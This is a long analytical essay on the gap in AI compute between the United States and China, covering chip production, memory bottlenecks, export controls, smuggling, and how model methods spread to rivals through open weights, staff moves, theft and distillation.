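Stockpiled parts belong in the first term because, until they run out, they let a country make more chips than its own suppliers could support. Chips that the country's companies rent in foreign data centres train models just as well, but they need a separate line because another government can cut off access to them.

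A year's production also differs from the installed stock, which includes everything bought in earlier years that still works. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the capacity at the end of that year was less than a year old. A country that falls behind in production will therefore soon fall behind in stock too.

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), based on the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, can perform about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as 0.5 H100e.

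Chip comparisons depend on the number format, because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places one version of Huawei's 950 between Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the H200. That ranking is probably based on the 950's speed on 4-bit numbers, which is twice its speed on 8-bit numbers. The H100 and H200 don't support the 4-bit format.

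A chip's usable speed also differs from its rated speed, because the chip sits idle when data reaches it too slowly or the software divides up the work badly. Epoch AI notes that switching software on one type of Nvidia rack raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens a second per chip. When a model is answering users, memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can fetch data) often matters more than arithmetic speed, and Huawei does better on that measure.

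ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute from how much AI the country uses. This requires guessing what share of installed chips is running at any moment. The central guess is 20 per cent, with a range of 10 to 30, and each percentage point changes the estimate by about 186,000 H100e. If that figure holds near the central guess, it implies a Chinese total of about 3.7 million H100e, and the full range implies anywhere from 2.5 million to 7.4 million. An estimate this imprecise can reveal a large error in a chip count but can't replace the count.

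### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

The most detailed public comparison is a 2026 Epoch AI study of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. The average Huawei chip has the computing power of about 0.59 H100 equivalents (H100e) and the average Nvidia chip about 3.9, so Huawei's output would total 880,000 H100e and Nvidia's 23 million. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips, each nearly seven times as powerful on average, giving it about 26 times the compute.

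The 1.5 million figure is based on an estimate of memory supply. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor and is scarce in China. Epoch AI therefore worked out how many chips each source of memory could support. The last column below applies its memory-to-chip conversion to each row.

| Source of memory | Ascend model | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
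| Slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| New Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The estimate of how many more chips Huawei could make from its HBM stockpile depends heavily on the share of Chinese purchases it is assumed to have received. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of them, or 10.4 million. The chips Huawei had already made used about 7.6 million, assuming a fifth of packages failed in assembly. That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 chips at eight stacks each and the same failure rate. (Memory smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.) The 280,000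 estimate falls to 150,000 if Huawei got 70 per cent of the stacks and rises to 410,000 if it got 90 per cent.

The smuggling figures are even weaker. They rest on unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung memory distributors, and on the assumption that all the extra revenue came from restricted HBM sold at $15 a gigabyte. Epoch AI itself calls this estimate highly speculative.

Even so, errors of this kind can't close the gap. If Huawei had twice as much foreign HBM as the table shows, its output would rise from 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's to about 5.5 per cent. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the share would reach 6 per cent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives similar figures of 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, even if Huawei makes 2 million chips in the first year and 4 million in the second.

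Huawei will probably use up its stockpile in 2026. Epoch AI projects that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. On the same basis, the 2026 gap is nearly 200 to 1, the source of the highest published ratio. This baseline understates Huawei's output because it leaves out chips with ordinary memory, which supply over two-fifths of Huawei's compute in 2026.

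Under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory factories, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. The 2030 range is a rough calculation, and both companies could miss their plans.

### How an earlier forecast turned out

Forecasts of Chinese chip production have a short record, but one from the research firm SemiAnalysis is old enough to check. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) forecast that Huawei would make 805,000 Ascends in 2025 and fewer than 1 million in 2026, unless it obtained more foreign HBM. The report also forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would supply enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026.

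Patel and colleagues were nearly right about the HBM bottleneck but underestimated how well engineers could work around it. Epoch AI now estimates that Chinese HBM will support 240,000 chips. But its total for 2026 is 50% higher than their ceiling, mainly because Huawei designed a chip around ordinary memory, an option they had considered and dismissed as unsuitable for leading models. They also expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, but it seems to have lasted longer.

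This check is not fully independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for memory production. Epoch AI's total for 2026 is also an estimate, although it matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship. Sources disagree even about past output. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites reports of 200,000 Ascends in 2024, while Patel and colleagues put that year's shipments at 507,000.

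### From two companies to two countries

The 26-fold gap between Huawei and Nvidia is a poor measure of the gap between China and the United States. Nvidia sells to customers worldwide, and American companies also use chips designed by Google, Amazon and AMD. China also has designers other than Huawei, which Epoch AI assumes accounts for about 80 per cent of the country's domestic AI compute production. That share would put national output for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100e.

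**Legal imports.** The United States has required export licences for its most powerful AI chips since 2022. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25 per cent of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips. The change did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

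Licences were a poor guide to deliveries. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the US Commerce Department approved sales of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so deliveries on that scale would have roughly equalled Huawei's entire output for 2026. But the records are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July a department official told Congress that very few H200s had arrived in China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

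Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200-generation products in its third quarter and stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each chip sold for $30,000, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. Sales could resume. In late November the Treasury secretary said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

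Chinese companies can also rent American chips that never enter China. Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained its Seed models on an American cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that of about 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, about 9 million were available to rent. That is the most China could have rented, and it probably rented far less because other customers use the same clouds.

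A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may shrink this channel. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries* (2026).

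Smuggled chips are the largest source of error in the total for China's compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. The low end of the range would instead give a total of about 1.6 million, and the high end about 2.9 million.

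The equivalent American figure is rougher. Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent, while Patel and colleagues put the American share of deployed compute above 70 per cent. If the American share stayed at 70 to 75 per cent, the United States would have had 14 to 15 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. That would be about seven times China's installed compute, or between five and nine times given the uncertainty about smuggling. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, nearly as much as all of China.

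Other published estimates of China's share differ because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's compute at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, but leaves out some of their chips. The 2 million estimate, which includes smuggled chips, would put the share at about 10 per cent.

China's stock of 2 million H100e is projected to grow by the end of 2026 by 1.1 million from its own factories and about 0.1 million from legal imports. Nvidia's output alone would more than double the world's stock, to about 44 million. China's share would then be about 7 per cent, or 9 per cent if it smuggled as much in 2026 as in all earlier years together. If the American share held steady, the American advantage over China would grow to between eight and ten to one. This assumes that buyers install everything Nvidia makes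 during the year, so the real change will be somewhat smaller.

### What holds Chinese production back

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit in 2026, and Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best. CXMT was devoting about 5,000 silicon wafers a month to HBM in late 2025. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that this will reach 30,000 a month by late 2026, 55,000 by late 2027 and 100,000 by late 2028. Smuggling could not replace that expansion. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would make only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

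A breakthrough in memory would quickly raise China's output of AI chips, because China has spare capacity to make processors. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM. That would be about 4 million H100e, or 17 per cent of Nvidia's output. The first sign would be shipments of the 950DT far above 240,000 a year and independent teardowns that find Chinese memory inside.

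Lithography machines print a chip's circuits on silicon. Export controls prevent SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from buying the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. SMIC has to expose each layer several times on older machines, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the Taiwanese process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects this twofold difference to last until 2030, and expects China to build working EUV machines only after that.

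Large chips are also more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the share of good chips is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the chip's area. Suppose 70 per cent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of AI chips measuring 800 square millimetres would. This is probably why Huawei cut the two processor dies (pieces of silicon) in its newest chip from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each, at the cost of some performance.

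Regular sales of Chinese-made chips with far more than the 137 million transistors per square millimetre expected of SMIC's next process would be much stronger evidence than a Chinese EUV prototype, which would prove little by itself.

Huawei can partly make up for larger circuits by putting more silicon into each package. It plans to quadruple performance per chip by 2028, mostly in this way. Its first AI chip to stack one processor die on top of another, a technique Huawei calls LogicFolding, is due in 2030. Nvidia expects to stack denser dies in 2028.

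Stacking makes the yield problem worse because both dies have to work. With the figures above, about half of two-die stacks of phone chips would work, but fewer than 2 per cent of two-die stacks of large AI chips would, even if the bonding never failed. Manufacturers can avoid wasting good dies by testing them before stacking, but this doesn't make large dies any easier to produce.

Packaging may still be the limit that China is best placed to overcome, since it has an experienced packaging industry and can legally buy most of the bonding equipment. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of that equipment, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. The rise is a noisy sign of progress in packaging AI chips, because it may partly reflect purchases by memory makers, which use similar tools. A Chinese AI chip with stacked processors on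 sale before 2030 would be clear evidence of that progress.

Huawei's programming tools are years behind Nvidia's, so customers get less out of each chip than its rated performance. Huawei tries to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system links up to 8,192, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, but distant chips share connections that can become congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well such a system performs.

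Software could improve faster than factories, since heavy use by Chinese laboratories would expose faults and give Huawei a reason to fix them. Those laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. If a leading Chinese laboratory trained its main model entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips while Nvidia chips were available, that would be evidence that the difference in usable performance had become much smaller.

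Electricity supply is more likely to slow the United States than China. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the chips in Epoch's worldwide count of 15 million H100e need over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100e. Even if Huawei's Ascend chips need three times as much power for the same work, the company's entire 2026 output would draw less than 2 gigawatts. China could easily supply that, since it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

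At the same rate, Nvidia's 2026 output would draw about 15 gigawatts, although its newer chips need less power per unit of compute. If American data centres can't connect to the grid quickly enough, some of those chips will sit in storage, and sales figures will overstate how much compute the United States can use. Delays in grid connections would be an earlier sign of this than chip sales.

### Trends that would preserve or end the advantage

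If CXMT produces far fewer than 55,000 HBM wafers a month in 2027, the American advantage will probably last longer than the central projections suggest. The gap in performance per chip matters just as much. On paper, Nvidia's best chip is now about seven times as fast as Huawei's, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027. It also expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's domestic supply to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would still be about 100 times behind in total compute in 2028, so more memory alone would no longer be enough to catch up.

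A widening gap in compute supports the follower's claim of a window and weakens the leader's.

Mass production of advanced Chinese HBM would reduce the advantage over several years, especially if Huawei also improved its chips. Working EUV machines would remove the main limit on those chips, but a factory would need time to reach high yields, so the effect on national compute would probably come in the 2030s.

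Large legal chip imports by China could end the US advantage much sooner. The Institute for Progress estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, that ratio would fall below 4. In the most extreme scenario, where other American companies also sold comparable chips to China, China would gain slightly more than the United States. Chinese demand is large enough to make this a serious possibility. Companies applied to send 3.4 million chips to China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The United States would therefore lose its compute advantage most quickly through a decision by its own government, which it could reverse without attacking anyone.

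## How quickly methods and models spread to a rival

China's shortage of compute would leave its models years behind if each country had to make every discovery for itself. Diffusion, the spread of methods, models and their use from the first developer or country to others, lets a follower skip much of that work. The faster diffusion happens, the less durable a lead is, no matter how many chips the leader buys.

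### The open-weight lag

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average three months and about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) behind closed ones. Later estimates of the delay were similar. Epoch AI put it at four months in May 2026, and in December Raschka put it at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A change of one month is too small to count as a trend, because the lag jumps with every release and Raschka used a different index. All three figures probably understate how far the open-weight models trailed, since those models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests. Still, the lag stayed short while American companies published less and the US government tightened its controls.

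A steady lag doesn't prove that the follower is copying. Two developers working independently at the same pace would also stay the same distance apart if one started later. Plentiful compute doesn't guarantee a short lag either. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot, but its model Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, at the level of Claude Fable 5, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

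Specific advances have taken between four and 14 months to reach China. It took 14 months for a Chinese model to surpass GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 came just over four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, a type of model that works through a problem at length before answering. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably matched the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview after six and a half months.

### Six routes to a rival

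| Route | Speed | What the follower gets | Trace | What could close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Days to read, months to apply | An idea, sometimes the full recipe | Citations and similar designs | Secrecy or delayed publication |
| Staff who move | Months | Unwritten know-how | Employment records, author lists | Better pay, contracts |
| Open-weight models | Hours to download | A finished model | Similar parameters and design | Keeping the weights private |
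| Distillation | Weeks | Selected skills | Odd account activity, borrowed phrasing | Blocking accounts, hiding the model's reasoning |
| Theft | Hours to copy, sometimes years to plan | Weights, code or chip designs | Network logs, often nothing public | Stronger security |
| Independent rediscovery | Months to years | The same result by the follower's own method | Records of its own experiments | Only limits on compute or talent |

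American laboratories have for years been limiting what a rival can learn from their published papers. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training method in 2023, citing competition as well as safety. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers for six months, which is about as long as the rival's whole lag. The growing secrecy also shows in Epoch AI's database, which labels its estimate of GPT-4's training compute "likely" and its estimate for GPT-5 "speculative", and has none for GPT-5.5.

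China's lag shortened from 14 months in May 2024 to a few months in 2026, despite secrecy. Either papers were never the main way methods spread, or other ways replaced them. Secrecy may still have slowed China somewhat; nobody knows how short the lag would have become without it.

Researchers who change employers take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run stable. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power, and that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Staff movement therefore probably benefits the United States on balance. A single senior recruit can still matter, though. Wu Yonghui, for example, left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research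 at ByteDance. Visa restrictions are a doubtful remedy, because they could send home the people whose knowledge the government wants to keep.

Open-weight models are the fastest legal route, and they currently spread mostly from China to other countries, because the best downloadable models are Chinese. The American start-up Thinking Machines used training examples generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of refining its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms would have barred it from using their models this way. A Chinese lead in a method would therefore be even less durable than an American one, as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their weights.

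A rival that steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once and needs only the chips to run it. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, takes up 2.8 terabytes. Copying that over a connection of one gigabit a second takes about six hours. If the developer limited data leaving the servers that hold the weights to one megabyte a second, copying would take about a month, giving the security team far more time to notice.

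Theft of methods is harder to stop because the files are small. American prosecutors charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding with uploading hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. They said the uploads began in May 2022, but Google didn't discover them until December 2023. A stolen model might never appear on a leaderboard, so public estimates of a rival's lag can't rule out theft. The benefit of a theft fades, however, unless the thief can steal again or learn to build the next model.

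A rival can rediscover a method independently, and knowing that the method is possible saves it much of the work. scaling01 suggests that catching up is easier than leading because the leader's models show which direction to take. When OpenAI announced in 2024 that its models improved if they reasoned for longer, every rival learned where to look, even though OpenAI kept the method secret.

China also has many teams that could make such rediscoveries. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. One is the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of June 2026, LongCat was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This ranking is weak evidence of ability because it partly reflects price. But the training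 run shows that a Chinese company can build a usable large model without Nvidia chips.

### What distillation can do

Distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the most disputed route. The term comes from a 2015 method in which a weaker "student" model learned to match all the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" assigned to possible answers. Commercial services seldom reveal all those probabilities, so developers now collect the teacher's answers and train the student to predict them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes this practice as a form of synthetic data. Developers can also have the teacher grade the student's own answers.

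Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, works quickly. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, which had first appeared that September, to make 10,750 bilingual training examples for an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes this case in its account of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. The review found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use.

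Distillation can work with very little data. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an Alibaba model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's first reasoning model on competition mathematics. A model can't learn mathematics from a thousand examples, so most of the knowledge must already have been in the Alibaba model. Distillation is therefore a cheap way to bring out skills in a strong model, but a developer still needs compute to build the strong model.

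### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Lawfare, Anthropic later accused operators linked to Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) goes further. It names those four companies together with StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the core of their strategy. It describes a grey market of "transfer stations", which pass requests on to American models and hide where they came from. It also alleges that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable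 5 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so if the allegation is right, the outputs of a new American model can be used to train a Chinese one within about five weeks.

The advisory has at least one error of detail. It says DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling several models between late 2024 and mid-2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. The mistake is a reason to want evidence that outsiders can check, though it doesn't refute the main charge.

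The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba, for example, did not respond to Reuters about the review. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitments. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In these remarks, neither the officials nor Tian denied that the exchanges took place.

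Traces of distillation in a model are hard to interpret. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues) looked for models that gave contradictory accounts of their own identity, such as which company had made them, and for models whose answers closely resembled another's. Most well-known models showed strong signs of distillation, and ByteDance's Doubao was one of three exceptions. A model can also pick up these traits from the large amount of AI-written text on the web, so they don't show that a company broke anyone's terms of use.

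### How much of the catch-up it explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer they give. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the American disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

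The number of exchanges is a poor measure of their effect. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on about 15.5 trillion, roughly 500 times as many. So little distilled text couldn't have supplied a Chinese model's general knowledge, but the *s1* experiment suggests that it could have greatly improved the model's reasoning, coding and use of software tools. The agencies say the companies were after those same skills.

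scaling01 tried to date the effect from the speed of progress. From around August to October 2025, Chinese companies improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index. That would fit a surge in distillation. It would also fit intensive training on the kinds of task that the index tests, or a lucky run by the two fastest-improving companies, and scaling01 doesn't think much of the estimate either.

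Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that training on outputs from leading models is an efficient way to start developing a model's reasoning, but is far from the primary driver of Chinese progress. On present evidence, this is more persuasive than the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development, because it explains why companies go to such trouble to get the data and fits the large amount of training they do without it.

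### Efficiency, and why scale matters to it

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, efficiency nearly tripled each year.

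A follower with few chips may gain less than that. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations of the same period in small models. Those innovations, together with others measured in published work, explained less than a 100-fold gain, out of an estimated 22,000-fold total. Most of the remaining gain that the researchers could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with compute.

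Suppose the gain from each year's new methods is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.1. A follower with 1/25 of the leader's compute would then get a gain about 1.4 times smaller, so a threefold improvement for the leader would be only a 2.2-fold improvement for the follower. The exponent is invented, and many innovations work equally well at any scale. But if the next big innovation, like the transformer, helps more at larger scale, publishing it would help the leader more than the follower.

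Large-scale compute also helps a laboratory find new methods, because some methods only show their benefits in large experiments. *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws (formulas that predict how a model improves with more compute and data) and reasoning models. A follower can copy such advances with few resources once they exist, but would struggle to get ahead by copying.

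### Reconciling the compute gap with a short lag

If efficiency multiplies by g each year, a follower that has S times less compute and relies on efficiency alone will match the leader's present model after

lag in years = ln S / ln g

If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a 25-fold shortfall corresponds to a lag of ln 25 / ln 3, or about 2.9 years. The observed lag is far shorter. At the same growth rate, a seven-month lag would correspond to only a 1.9-fold shortfall.

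| Comparison | Shortfall | Lag if only efficiency made it up |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026 | About 25 | 2.9 years |
| Training compute of Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 | About 11 | 2.2 years |
| Chinese and American installed compute, end of 2025 | About 7 | 1.8 years |
| Shortfall that would produce a seven-month lag | 1.9 | 7 months |

A gap in chip production matters much less for training a single model, because no training run uses a country's entire annual output. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 1,900 of them could do that in 90 days, which is less than a thousandth of China's estimated stock. GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations, would have needed about 21,000 for the same period. A national shortage matters more when a company wants to run many experiments,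 serve millions of users or train a much larger model.

Kimi K2.5 came out 5.7 months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on the ECI, using about one-eleventh of the training compute. If efficiency triples every year, it improves by a factor of 1.7 in 5.7 months, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Similarly, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released in July 2025, outscored Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released five months earlier, with about a seventh of the compute.

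Part of that sevenfold remainder is probably measurement error. Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative, and if OpenAI used half as much, the remainder halves. Public tests also make the lag look too short. If K2.5 was really ten months behind, efficiency had time to rise 2.5-fold instead of 1.7-fold. With both corrections, the remainder is about 2.3.

Distillation, copied methods and good engineering could plausibly make up for a 2.3-fold gap in compute. A follower can skip the leader's failed experiments and start its main training run with settings that others have already proved. Some American training runs may also have wasted compute. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4 is 86 times its figure for K2.5, but K2.5 scored slightly higher less than seven months later. The short lag is therefore compatible with the compute gap, and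 doesn't imply that Chinese companies secretly have as many chips as American ones.

Newer models may be harder for rivals to match. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (KIberblick, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to the development of Kimi K3. If leading models keep growing and good methods depend more on scale, a rival with a fixed shortfall in computing power will find it harder to stay close behind.

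### What happens when the access is cut

The September advisory recommends that American companies look for suspicious accounts, such as those that use far more than their subscription would suggest. It also recommends that they subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful, and share what they know with each other, since a campaign spread over several providers can look harmless to each of them.

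Some distillation will survive efforts to stop it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct campaigns fairly easy to stop, but thinks it is harder to stop people buying conversations that others have had with American models. China has also warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

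If Chinese progress slows once the crackdown cuts access to American models, much of the catch-up depended on those models; otherwise, most of it was home-grown. The first reports suggest some slowing. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In the same month Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let the model match others about three or four times as large.

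One late model is weak evidence that distillation mattered a great deal, because AI companies often miss deadlines. If Z.ai had a 60 per cent chance of being late when distillation mattered that much and a 40 per cent chance when it didn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. GLM-5.4 is equally weak evidence of home-grown progress until someone independent has tested Z.ai's claim.

The American rule on overseas data centres, which took effect on 19 November, also complicates the test. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its foreign compute entirely. Slower Chinese progress in 2027 could therefore come from either the compute rule or an end to distillation. Comparing companies would help to separate the two causes. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary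 setback, worst for independent laboratories such as Moonshot and Z.ai and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. ByteDance has such data but also rents American compute. The compute rule is the more likely cause if ByteDance slows down as much as the independents, and the end of distillation is more likely if only the independents slow down.

Chinese developers may also switch to different teacher models, the models whose answers they train on. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, notes that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to replace Claude or GPT as teachers. A laboratory could thus keep using data that originally came from American models without querying them again. It may also have enough stored answers for its next release. Continued progress in the first half of 2027 would therefore be weaker evidence of home-grown ability than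 continued progress a year later.

A successful crackdown would make the American lead last longer. Like a wider compute gap, it would strengthen China's claim of a window and weaken America's.

By the end of 2027, the lag on unpublished tests should help show whether China's catch-up was mostly borrowed or home-grown. The chance that the lag has grown beyond a year might be 0.6 if the catch-up was mostly borrowed and 0.3 if it was home-grown, since the compute rule could also lengthen the lag. That gives a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of borrowing. For a lag still under ten months, the chances might be 0.1 and 0.5, a ratio of 5 in favour of home-grown progress. Continued Chinese progress would be stronger evidence than a slowdown, because two restrictions began at almost the same time and either could cause a slowdown.

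## What DeepSeek's 2025 releases showed

Methods were already spreading quickly from the United States to China before January 2025, but many people first noticed that month, when DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, published R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning model. Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any American company before it. Commentators explained the event in four main ways, each of which implied something different about the next 18 months. Enough time has passed to check those predictions, so the episode can help readers interpret the next surprise.

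### From V3 to V4

DeepSeek was less of an outsider than it seemed. It belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using machine learning. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, High-Flyer had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, and only a few Chinese technology companies had more.

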